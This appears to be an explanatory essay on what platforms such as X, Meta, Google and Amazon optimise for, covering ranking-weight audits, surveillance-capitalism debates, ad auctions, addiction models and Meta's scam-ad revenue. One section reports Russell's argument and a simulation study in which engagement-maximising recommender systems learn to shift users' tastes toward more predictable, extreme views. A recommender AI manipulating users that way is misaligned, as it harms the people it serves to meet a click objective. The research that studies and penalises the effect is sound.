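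The result is good evidence that the form of a scoring formula matters as well as its weights, but weaker evidence about misinformation. In the real data, low-credibility posts received on average only about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones, so the gate takes exposure from posts that already had less of it. The effect is also modest, with the low-credibility share of exposure falling by about 8% at a demanding threshold. The gate did not reduce engagement in the simulation, but the simulation did not account for users changing their habits, the model being retrained or creators learning to attract replies.

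More awkwardly, among the 400 posts that a language model rated, the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. Posts that had attracted Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks, also relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts did. This may well be because people reply to false claims to dispute them. Li and Gao accept that the gate doesn't detect misinformation, and found that their results held when they divided quick reactions from slow ones in other ways. Even so, Facebook's experience with comments is a reason to doubt that effort is a sign of thought, since a furious reply also takes effort.

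### What the published code leaves out

Li and Gao could rebuild the 2023 formula because X had published its weights. X's next major update, released in September 2025, gave outsiders much less information. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited that update, about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source, setting aside code that the current system never reaches. In 13 cases they could trace no further because they had reached something X had not released, such as a model, an outside service, a list or a setting.

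The published code omitted most of what an observer would need to identify an objective. All 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, and X set the real values elsewhere. For 22 of them, the code allowed any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader could not tell whether X was promoting or suppressing the action. For reports, the limits ruled out a positive weight. X also withheld the ranking models and the instructions Grok used to decide that a post was spam or "low quality".

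Twitter's published code doesn't show how much paid verification affects a post's reach. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for others. Doubling a score doesn't double a post's audience, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that year that only Twitter could know the effect, and only if it had run an A/B test. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer operated in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still received the author's verification status as an input. The model may have learned to favour paying authors, to disfavour them or to ignore their status.

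Old code can also mislead readers. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that no longer existed, all in leftover code from 2023. These included 17 engagement weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone searching the files for damaging passages could easily have reported rules that X had stopped using.

Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the separate repository that X opened in January 2026. In August, X released the values of the ranking weights there, which were the most important item on their list. According to Antipov, the release also included the code that X uses to train and run its model, with synthetic data for experiments. Outsiders still lack the histories of real users, from which the model learns what to show each person.

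### What code can prove about an objective

Published weights can refute some claims about a platform. If X runs the code it published in August, its ranking system subtracts heavily for predicted mutes and reports, so it doesn't treat every reaction as good. It also doesn't rank posts by viewing time alone. But it gives a hostile reply the same weight as a grateful one, except where a separate label or filter intervenes.

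All of this depends on whether X runs the code it published, which nobody outside the company can tell from the files. Messing wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the code released in 2023 looked authentic but heavily redacted. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check the running system against the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until someone does, the August weights are X's own detailed account of its system. X is also testing a tool that tells users whether its systems have limited the reach of their posts, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports. That could expose some discrepancies, but both the code and the tool's reports would come from X.

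Even authentic code would not show how a feed affects people, because the effects also depend on what the model has learned from past behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that an August study led by Stanford researchers found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest, which a list of weights would not have shown.

The formula also doesn't explain why X chose its weights. Mick's record of the "not interested" weight runs from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10%, and the last is almost exactly 5%. These round steps suggest that engineers are adjusting the weight and watching how another measure responds, perhaps retention, complaints or time spent. If so, that measure is a better guide to X's objective than the weights are.

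## Surveillance: behavioural data as the objective

X's model can predict a reply only because X has kept records of earlier replies. Such records are central to what Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, calls surveillance capitalism. She argues that platforms gather far more behavioural data than their services need because other businesses will pay for the predictions it makes possible. In her account, competition to predict better then pushes companies to watch people more closely and eventually to steer them.

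### From search logs to predictions for sale

Zuboff (2019) begins with Google, which at first treated its search logs as waste and then learned to use them to improve its results. Someone who types "plummer" and then "plumber" helps the search engine correct the next person's spelling. Zuboff calls this the behavioural value reinvestment cycle, in which all the value in people's data returns to them as better search and the company has nothing left over to sell.

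In 2001, with investors pressing for revenue after the dot-com crash, Google began using its logs to match advertisements to searches. The logs could help predict, for example, whether someone would click on a plumber's advertisement. Zuboff calls the data beyond what a service needs "behavioural surplus". Machine learning turns it into "prediction products", which businesses buy in "behavioural futures markets", the first of which were auctions for online advertisements. Since the buyers are businesses, she describes users as the source of the raw material rather than as the customers or the product. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she extends the market to anyone with an interest in predicting or influencing behaviour.

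Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff attributes this growth to behavioural surplus, but part of it probably came from matching advertisements to search queries rather than to profiles of individuals. A search for "emergency plumber" reveals what a person wants without any record of her past. According to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff's book traces the origin of surveillance capitalism to a 2003 patent on generating user information for targeted advertising; before that, Google had linked advertisements only to search queries.

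Zuboff then describes three pressures on companies that sell predictions. They need a large volume of data, and they also need variety, so they collect data from homes and cars as well as web pages, and on voices, faces and moods as well as clicks. By 2018, Amazon had made deals with builders to install its speakers in the ceilings of new houses. Finally, companies learn that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it, which Zuboff calls "economies of action".

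Predicting behaviour helps a platform find likely buyers, while shaping it increases the number of people who buy. Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 will buy a mattress this month. An advertiser who reaches 100 of the 1,000 at random will find about five buyers. With good data, the platform might choose 100 people who include 40 of the buyers, but the total is still 50. If the platform also shaped behaviour, the total might rise to 55.

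Zuboff's evidence that companies shape behaviour includes the game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for visits, and a data scientist at a drugstore chain who said its software could make 5% of people do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. She also cites Facebook's experiment on the emotional tone of posts, published in 2014, in which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered the feeds of about 689,000 users. The share of emotional words in what those users then wrote changed by a tenth of a percentage point or less. These examples establish that companies try to shape behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that companies can do it reliably.

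### Persuasion or monopoly

The writer and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow, in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*, attacks this last stage. He agrees that companies such as Google and Facebook sell persuasion to advertisers, but thinks Zuboff takes their sales pitches too literally. He argues that they mostly deliver segmenting, which means finding people who are already likely to want something. It has always made sense to advertise nappies near maternity wards, and a platform can do the same kind of targeting far more precisely. He finds this creepy, but argues that it doesn't deprive anyone of free will. In the mattress example, segmenting finds the 40 buyers without creating any new ones.

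Doctorow attributes the platforms' real influence to monopoly. If Google put a false length for the Brooklyn Bridge at the top of its results, many people would believe it, even if Google knew nothing about them, because it handles more than 86% of searches and few people look past the first results. In *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), on his blog Pluralistic, he adds that lock-in lets companies decide which apps people can use and who may repair their devices. He still considers the data dangerous because others can use it to compromise or silence opponents.

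Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, accepts that the largest companies form an oligopoly but considers antitrust law insufficient. She argues that when companies earn revenue by turning human behaviour into a commodity, their economic power also gives them a power to govern that ordinary monopolists lack. She has also objected that a break-up might only replace two surveillance capitalists with ten. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, argued that surveillance and monopoly both do serious damage.

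Zuboff and Doctorow disagree mainly about harm and remedies. A company could organise itself around collecting data even if using the data to persuade people almost never worked, as long as advertisers believed it did. Doctorow's doubts about persuasion therefore count against Zuboff's account of the companies' power more than against her account of what they pursue.

### The simpler explanation: profit

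Evgeny Morozov, in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long review of Zuboff's book, grants that firms supported by advertising have reasons to extract ever more data, but objects that she treats this as a new economic order without explaining how the digital economy as a whole produces value. According to cristobalrn's Spanish summary of the review (2021), also titled *Capitalism's new clothes*, Morozov's alternative is that technology companies, like all companies, need long-run profitability. They seek it by outgrowing rivals, shifting costs onto others and using political influence, and they collect data where it helps.

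Morozov tests the two theories on companies that fit Zuboff's scheme badly. Amazon uses data from its Kindle reader to help users find relevant books as well as to sell advertising. Uber earned little from advertising and lost billions of dollars a year, and its investors were paying for a chance to defeat its competitors. He also calls part of Zuboff's reasoning circular, because she explains what surveillance capitalists do by the imperatives of surveillance capitalism.

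Morozov's later essay *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* compares Google with the music service Spotify. Both offer free, personalised services and sell advertising alongside them. Yet Spotify lost $810 million in 2020, while Google's parent company earned $41 billion. Morozov attributes the gap to the cost of content. Spotify spent $10 billion on licences between 2006 and 2018, whereas Google pays nothing comparable for the pages it indexes. He argues that if Google had to pay for each result on the first page, no amount of personal data would make search so profitable.

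The comparison is good evidence of where Google's profits come from, but weaker evidence of what Google optimises for. Free indexing may explain the profits even if Google's engineers spend their days improving predictions about users. Zuboff can also reply that she never denies the profit motive. She writes that surveillance capitalism keeps the old laws of competition and profit maximisation and adds new ones. On this reading, data is a means to profit even in her theory, and the dispute is about whether companies can give up behavioural data. Morozov expects them to do so whenever something else is more profitable, while Zuboff expects them to be unable to.

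### Control over where attention goes

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato (2024), in *Algorithmic attention rents*, also treat data as a means to an end, but for them the end is economic rent, which is profit above the normal competitive rate that comes from controlling something scarce. They argue that for platforms the scarce thing is users' attention, as Herbert Simon had observed, and that a dominant platform can take more of it than it needs to earn a normal return.

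A growing platform has to send people to the most relevant items or they will leave. Once it dominates its market and growth slows, it can make the results worse without losing many users. It may fill the top of the screen with advertisements or favour its own products, and sellers then have to pay for the visibility they used to get by being relevant. Users lose time and get poorer choices, even though the service stays free.

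O'Reilly and colleagues propose measuring the rent by comparing what the platform shows with its "organic" results, which are those its own ranking system would place highest before any self-serving change. If a shop's system would put a cheap, well-reviewed kettle first, but the shop gives the first four places to sponsored kettles, the difference between the two lists indicates the rent. The shop could do this to a first-time visitor it knows nothing about. This is the clearest difference from Zuboff's account, in which the company's power comes from what it knows.

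O'Reilly and colleagues concede that data helps market leaders stay ahead, because more users provide more data, which improves results. They also think many people experience personalisation as a benefit, which makes it hard to separate data that serves the user from surplus. However, their own measure relies on the organic ranking being the best the platform can do for users. If engineers have already tuned that ranking to clicks or viewing time, a feed could match it exactly and still waste people's attention.

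### What companies collect, and what tracking earns

The most detailed official account of platforms' data collection comes from the US Federal Trade Commission. In December 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to answer questions about their data practices. Its staff report, *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), found that companies gathered data about both users and non-users, bought more from data brokers and could keep much of it indefinitely. Some did not delete all of a user's data when asked. The staff blamed business models that reward mass collection, chiefly through targeted advertising.

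A company that cared only about profit might keep records it has no clear use for, because storage is cheap, deletion takes engineering work, and old records may turn out to be useful. We would also expect a company to keep such records if data were an end in itself, so the practice doesn't distinguish between the two objectives. What happens to revenue when a company loses data is a better guide.

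Early estimates of the value of tracking varied widely. In *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) estimated from advertising sales at a large American media company that a publisher earned only about 4% more when a tracking cookie was available. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting brought in 52% less than comparable advertisements shown to those who had not. The studies used different samples and adjusted differently for who gets tracked. Both cover publishers that sell space through exchanges, not platforms with extensive data of their own.

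Apple caused a larger shock in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused. Facebook could still see what they did on Facebook, but it often could no longer tell whether they bought something after clicking on an advertisement. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta advertisements aimed at likely buyers, which depended on that information, with advertisements aimed at likely clickers, which did not. After Apple's change, the click rate of advertisements aimed at likely buyers fell by more than a third relative to the others. Sales suffered most at small firms that relied on Meta.

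In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2022) used an experiment to measure what advertisers would lose without data from outside the platform. For a small share of each campaign's audience, Meta chose whom to show advertisements by their likelihood of clicking, without using records of purchases elsewhere. The researchers used comparison groups who saw no advertisement to work out how many customers each method had added. The median cost of an extra customer was $43.88 with the outside data and would rise by 37%, to $60.19, without it.

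Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which was campaigning against Apple's change, but the study's design is strong. The result counts against the most sceptical reading of Doctorow, because the advertisements added customers who would not have bought otherwise. It doesn't establish anything like mind control, since an advertisement can add a customer simply by telling the right person that a product exists.

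Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Its revenue fell slightly in 2022, then grew by about 16% in 2023 with the prompt still in place. Many things affected those totals, including the wider advertising market, but the recovery suggests that Meta could partly replace the lost records with better models and data from its own apps. Because Meta could estimate the data's value in dollars and find partial substitutes for it, the data looks like an input to its business rather than the objective.

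### Posts and conversations as training data

Training AI models gives companies a use for behavioural data besides advertising. Before its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit disclosed contracts worth $203 million over two to three years to license its users' posts and other data. Meta began training its models on the public posts of adult users in the European Union in May 2025. In *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*, an interview reposted by the forum user cbabe (2025), Zuboff calls AI a continuation of surveillance capitalism that is "still based on theft".

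Training language models fits her theory only partly. A company that trains a model on a post about tap washers wants to learn how people write and how taps work, and has no need to predict what the post's author will do next. This is closer to the free indexing that Morozov describes than to behavioural surplus. In *Where is digital technology taking us*, a reply to Morozov, Cédric Durand reports Morozov's further argument that the $320 billion which Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to invest in AI infrastructure by 2025 is an example of ordinary competition for profit.

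Zuboff's chain applies more exactly to what people type to AI assistants. In December 2025 Meta started using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and advertisements in most countries. Meta has to process a conversation for the assistant to answer, but when it later uses that conversation to choose an advertisement, the conversation becomes behavioural surplus in Zuboff's original sense.

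### Does a reward for clicks make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a version of Zuboff's final stage that nobody has to intend. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that software rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what a person likes or by changing her so that her clicks become easier to predict. He suggests that people with more extreme political views may be easier to predict, so the software could come to make people more extreme even if it has no representation of politics.

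The mechanism depends on how far ahead the software looks. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of a varied selection of posts. She clicks on only 30% of posts from one political camp, but after seeing ten of them she comes to like them and clicks on 70%. For N posts, the expected clicks are:

varied feed = 0.4N

narrow feed = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (N − 10) = 0.7N − 4, for N of ten or more

Software that maximises the chance of a click on the next post chooses the varied feed, which has a 40% chance of a click, compared with 30% for the narrow feed. Software that maximises total clicks chooses the narrow feed once N reaches 14. Over 100 posts, the narrow feed would get 66 clicks and the varied feed 40. The software gets the higher total by changing her views, although nobody has told it to change them.

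Russell emphasises predictability, but a system that counts clicks is rewarded for making users more predictable only when they also click more. Someone who clicks on 2% of everything is more predictable than someone who clicks on half, but produces much less reward.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested the mechanism on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. Systems trained to maximise long-term engagement made those tastes easier to satisfy. The researchers then trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how a new system would shift users' tastes, and penalised shifts outside a range they defined as safe, such as the change that would have happened without the system's influence. The penalised systems avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced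 engagement.

The simulation shows that the incentive exists if people change in the way the researchers assumed, but not whether real people do. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and varied how one-sided its recommendations were for nearly 9,000 people. Political attitudes barely changed. But each person used the site only briefly, and the system was not learning how to change anyone, so the experiment can't rule out slow shifts over months.

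The argument also assumes that feeds take into account how posts will change users, and many don't. X's published formula scores each post by adding up the reader's predicted reactions to it, with no term for how the post will change the reader's tastes. But managers may select for such changes without meaning to. If they keep whichever version of a feed produces the most activity after several weeks, they will favour a version that has changed its users in a profitable direction, even though the code wasn't written to do that.

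### When data and revenue conflict

Distinguishing Zuboff's theory from Morozov's would require finding a company that knowingly gave up revenue to collect data it had no plan to profit from later, or one that gave up a rich source of data because something else was more profitable.

Amazon's Echo speakers seem to be a way to make money rather than to collect data for its own sake. Zuboff treats them as a source of behavioural data, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. But a company may also sell a speaker cheaply in the hope that people will shop through it. Amazon later cut jobs in the division, and in 2025 it introduced a version of the assistant that costs $19.99 a month for people who don't subscribe to Prime. It would have had little reason to charge for the device's best features if household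 data were the goal.

Meta has come closer to the opposite trade, giving up data for money. Since November 2023 it has offered Europeans a subscription without advertisements, at first for €9.99 a month on the web, and has said that it does not use subscribers' data for advertising. European regulators had forced Meta to act, and it still collects data from subscribers for other purposes. Even so, it chose to set a price at which it would stop using their data for advertising, the use central to Zuboff's theory.

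## Profit: engagement as an input to revenue

Meta's subscription fits economists' usual view of clicks, minutes and data as inputs that a company pursues only as far as they add to profit. On this view, a platform will give up engagement whenever that earns it more, and will annoy its users until any further annoyance would lose more money than it brings in.

### Four numbers behind advertising revenue

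A platform funded by advertising earns

revenue = users × minutes per user × advertisements per minute × price per advertisement

Suppose a million people use a hypothetical platform for 40 minutes a day and see an advertisement every two minutes, and advertisers pay one cent for each one shown. Daily revenue is $200,000. The company then shows 10% more advertisements per minute. If people respond by staying for 38 minutes, revenue rises to $209,000, but if they stay for only 35, it falls to $192,500. With the same number of users and the same price, the change raises revenue if minutes fall by less than 9.1% (1 − 1/1.10). If it reduced use by two minutes, a company that cared only about profit would make the change, but a company that cared only about attention would not.

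*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people react to advertisements on Facebook. Its 1,810 American participants installed a browser extension on their computers. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most advertisements from some of them for another six weeks. Those people saw 82% fewer advertisements but spent only 6% more time on Facebook. A nine-year experiment on Facebook found a similarly weak response.

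If people reacted just as weakly to extra advertisements, Facebook could show 10% more, lose about 1% of the time users spend on it and raise revenue by about 9%. Either the company is passing up that revenue, or the gain would be smaller in practice. More advertising space may lower the price of each advertisement, and people may react more strongly, or leave, once a feed is crowded. The experiment can't test these possibilities because it only removed advertisements.

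Facebook seems to ration advertisements as a profit-seeking company would. Advertisements made up about 13% of the average feed, and 67% of the daily variation in that share came from lasting differences between people. In the researchers' model, the most profitable policy is to show more advertisements to people who mind them less, and fewer to people whose presence attracts others.

### How an auction combines revenue and user experience

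Platforms usually sell advertising space by automated auction, and the highest bid doesn't always win. Meta tells advertisers that it ranks their advertisements by

total value = bid × predicted response rate + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a sale. Multiplying the bid by the predicted chance of that result gives its value each time the platform shows the advertisement. The quality term raises or lowers the total according to how users are likely to feel about the advertisement. Google also combines bids with predicted clicks and measures of quality.

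| Invented advertisement | Bid per sale | Chance of a sale | Bid × chance | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress | $30 | 0.10% | 3.0 cents | +0.5 | **3.5** |
| Share-trading scheme | $80 | 0.05% | 4.0 cents | −1.0 | 3.0 |

The mattress advertisement wins, and in a common form of auction its advertiser pays just enough to keep its place, which here is 2.5 cents. Without the quality terms, the share-trading scheme's advertisement would win and its advertiser would pay 3.0 cents. The platform therefore gives up half a cent to show a better advertisement.

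Including a quality term for advertisements doesn't prove that the platform cares about its users, because bad advertisements may also cost it money later. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this by replacing some people's advertisements with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. Over the longer run, those people spent 13% less time on Facebook. A company interested only in profit would therefore include a quality term and set it at the level that earned the most over time.

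### When competition makes services more addictive

Competition between platforms can fail to protect users, even though users can leave a platform that treats them badly. Ichihashi and Kim (2022) show why in *Addictive Platforms*. In their model, each platform earns money in proportion to the attention it receives and chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worthwhile to join, but it gives users who have joined more reason to spend another minute on it. Users foresee this when they decide which platforms to join.

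They illustrate the model with a user who gets 1 − e^−(a − d) from spending attention a on a platform of addictiveness d, and who loses 0.5 for each unit of attention she spends. Solving it for two limits on her total attention gives these results:

| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | **0.151** |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.307 | 0 |
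| 1.0 | Two | 0.163 | **0.072** |

When there is only one platform, a user with little attention to spare gives it all of that attention anyway, so the platform gains nothing by being addictive. When there are two, each can take attention from the other, and both become more addictive without increasing the total attention she gives them. She would gain 0.218 if neither did this. When she has more attention available, a single platform makes its service so addictive that she barely wants to join. Competition then helps her, because she can refuse one service and keep the other.

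The result depends on how full people's days already are, and it assumes a single user who understands what she is joining and has no friends on the platform who would keep her there. Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms paid by a fixed fee do not make their services addictive, because they earn nothing from extra minutes. In some cases, though, the user is still better off with the free services. Addictive services give her more reason to spend extra time on them, so she gains more by refusing one platform and using the others. Each platform therefore has to offer her more to make her join.

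In *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, Bhargava (2023) models an addictive design that keeps some users on a platform for longer and drives others away. A subscription service that avoids such designs can win over the people who dislike them, but it struggles when people mainly want to be on the platform everyone else uses. Bhargava assumes that the subscription service behaves well, so the model doesn't explain why it would.

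### When advertisements mislead some users

In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) ask when a platform would choose advertising over subscriptions. In their model, ads give users useful information about whether a product suits them, but sometimes make an unsuitable product look good. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the advertiser has tailored the message to them.

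In the paper's example, a product suits half of all users. The advertisement makes a good impression on 70% of the people it suits and 30% of the people it doesn't. A sophisticated user raises her estimate that the product suits her to 70% after a good impression and lowers it to 30% after a bad one. Her average estimate stays at 50%, so advertising doesn't change how much sophisticated users buy in total. A naive user, who thinks an unsuitable product never makes a good impression, raises her estimate to 100% after a good impression and lowers it to 23% after a bad one. Her average estimate rises to about 62%, and she buys more.

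All the extra sales therefore come from naive users. If advertisements are misleading enough, the platform chooses advertising and shows as much of it as naive users will tolerate, which is a lot because they overestimate how informative the advertisements are. Both groups are then worse off than if the platform did not exist. Naive users buy things that don't suit them, and their extra demand raises the product's price for everyone. Letting the platform also offer a paid plan makes heavy advertising more likely, because the advertising no longer drives sophisticated users away.

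The claim that advertising leaves sophisticated users' total purchases unchanged depends on a convenient assumption about demand. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that naive users would still be more profitable under other assumptions. They also say the model fits search engines poorly.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues view advertising more favourably. Their simulations, based on the Facebook experiment, suggest that advertising earns at least as much as subscriptions and leaves users better off, because people mind advertisements far less than they mind paying. But the two studies measure different things, and this one covers how people used and valued the platform, not whether they regretted what they bought. If misleading advertisements cause people to waste money elsewhere, a study of this kind would miss most of the harm.

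### The most profitable feed and the best one

In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2025) compare the feed that earns the most with the feed that does users the most good. Each viewer in their model cares about one topic. Creators differ in topic and ability, and they work harder if more people will see their posts. The platform mixes these posts with advertisements, which viewers can't skip and get nothing from.

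The platform may profit from showing people posts that don't interest them. Take a creator of ability 1 whose topic appeals to a quarter of viewers. Suppose each unit of attention costs a viewer 0.1 and is worth 1 to the creator, and that effort e costs him e². The quality of his work is his ability times his effort, and the platform can demand effort until its cost equals the value of the attention he receives. The viewers' total gain is then

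shown to interested viewers: 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.10

shown to everyone: 0.25 × 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.15

Reaching everyone doubles the creator's effort from 0.5 to 1, and the improvement for interested viewers outweighs the time uninterested viewers waste. The platform then adds advertisements until viewers barely find the feed worth reading. With these numbers, the most profitable feed shows creators of ability below 0.2 to nobody, those between 0.2 and 0.4 only to interested viewers, those between 0.4 and 0.8 to interested viewers and some uninterested ones, and those above 0.8 to everyone.

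Chen and colleagues then consider a platform that maximises welfare. If it gives enough weight to viewers, it shows the same posts to the same people as a profit-seeking platform would, but without advertisements. The profit-seeking platform first makes its feed as valuable as possible to viewers as a group, because that leaves more room for advertisements.

This is the strongest theoretical case that pursuing profit also serves users, but in the example it holds only if the benevolent platform counts a viewer's gain at least 20 times as heavily as a creator's, because creators gain so much from being seen. If the platform cared more about creators, it would admit less able ones and ask less of them. The model also assumes that viewers know what their feed is worth and leave if it isn't worth their time. This assumption fails for Acemoglu's naive users.

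### Meta's limit on fighting scams

Fraudulent advertisements bring in revenue but harm the people who believe them. Reuters described internal Meta documents about them in November and December 2025, in articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower, but declined to give it.

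In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge called this a revenue guardrail. Bing had used a guardrail for the opposite purpose, to protect users from changes made for revenue. Stone said that Meta's figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

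If the $135 million was a limit, it was less strict than it looks. When a platform blocks an advertisement, another takes its place, so the company loses only the difference in price. In the invented auction, replacing the share-trading scheme with the mattress costs half a cent out of three. At that ratio, $135 million would cover removing $810 million of scam advertising, which is still far less than $9 billion, or 10% of Meta's revenue for the half-year.

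Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. It charged other suspects more by penalising them in the auction. If the share-trading scheme raised its bid enough to win despite its quality score, it would pay 4.5 cents, compared with 3.0 in an auction that ignored quality. Meta would therefore sell fewer such advertisements but earn more from each. Stone said the penalty was meant to make scammers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue.

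The documents also compare expected fines of up to $1 billion with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. According to one document from November 2024, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

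Events in China are stronger evidence about Meta's priorities, because the company had found that enforcement worked there. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. According to a document, the team was then "asked to pause" after "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Staff later asked whether Meta would punish large Chinese agencies whose accounts were running banned advertisements, and a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

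Several plaintiffs have since sued Meta. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue it over scams (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state alleges that Meta knowingly exposed people to fraud and that its AI tools helped to create some of the advertisements. No court has yet upheld these claims, which rely partly on the Reuters articles. In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims. That ruling doesn't settle whether Meta tolerated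 fraud for profit.

### Search results at Google and Amazon

Emails from the US government's antitrust case against Google show a dispute between the people who ran search and those who sold advertisements beside it. In February 2019 search revenue was falling short of plan, and managers declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem. Ben Gomes, the head of search, objected that his team was becoming too involved with advertising. He pointed out that Google could easily get more searches by making the product worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction. Bing had discovered the same effect by accident. That spring Jerry Dischler, a senior advertising executive, pressed colleagues for ways to increase searches and warned that missing the target again would hurt the share price.

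The emails show that revenue targets put pressure on the search team, but not that Google made its results worse. Google says its advertising systems do not affect its unpaid results.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that a 2020 Google study had indicated the company could make search significantly worse without losing revenue, and that Google set advertising prices without regard to what rivals charged. Yet he described Google's search engine as the best in the industry and credited the company with continual innovation. If quality had so little effect on revenue, a company that looked only at the next few quarters would have spent less on it. Google may have kept investing because it feared a future rival, or because its engineers cared about good results for their own sake.

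Shops face a more direct trade-off between advertising revenue and sales, because an irrelevant advertisement can displace a product that the customer would have bought. Bergemann and Bonatti note in *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* that paid listings are a significant source of revenue for Amazon. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states alleged in an antitrust suit that Amazon filled its search results with advertisements it knew to be irrelevant, which staff called "defects". According to the complaint, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because they earned more than Amazon lost in sales.

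If the FTC's allegation is true, Amazon knew the advertisements harmed its customers and decided the harm was worth accepting. That would fit the profit theory better than any theory based on engagement or data. Amazon has said the suit is wrong on the facts and the law. In 2024 a judge allowed the FTC's claims to proceed but did not decide whether they are true.

### Owners who can afford other aims

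*Advertising is an emergent property* describes how many platforms forgo advertising revenue at first, out of concern for users' experience or their own reputation, and start selling advertisements once they have matured. A company might wait purely for profit, since it earns more from advertisements after it has attracted a large audience. But if any sacrifice can count as an investment, no single decision could refute the theory that platforms pursue profit. A better test is whether an owner accepts losses that have little prospect of paying off.

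Some founders have the power to do so. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, although he owns a much smaller share of the company. He told investors in 2012 that Facebook made money to build better services, not the other way round. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division has lost more than $60 billion since 2020. Outside shareholders might have put a stop to these losses if they had been able to.

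This freedom doesn't necessarily extend to how the feed is run, because an owner with expensive ambitions may push the advertising business harder to fund them. In July 2025 Zuckerberg assured investors that Meta's existing business could pay for its enormous spending on AI.

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter is the best counterexample to the profit theory. In April 2022, while bidding for the company, he said he did not care about the economics at all. He bought it that October for $44 billion, and in July 2023 he said its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. When advertisers left later that year over one of his posts, he publicly swore at them and said he did not want them back. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after a post by President Biden drew more views than his.

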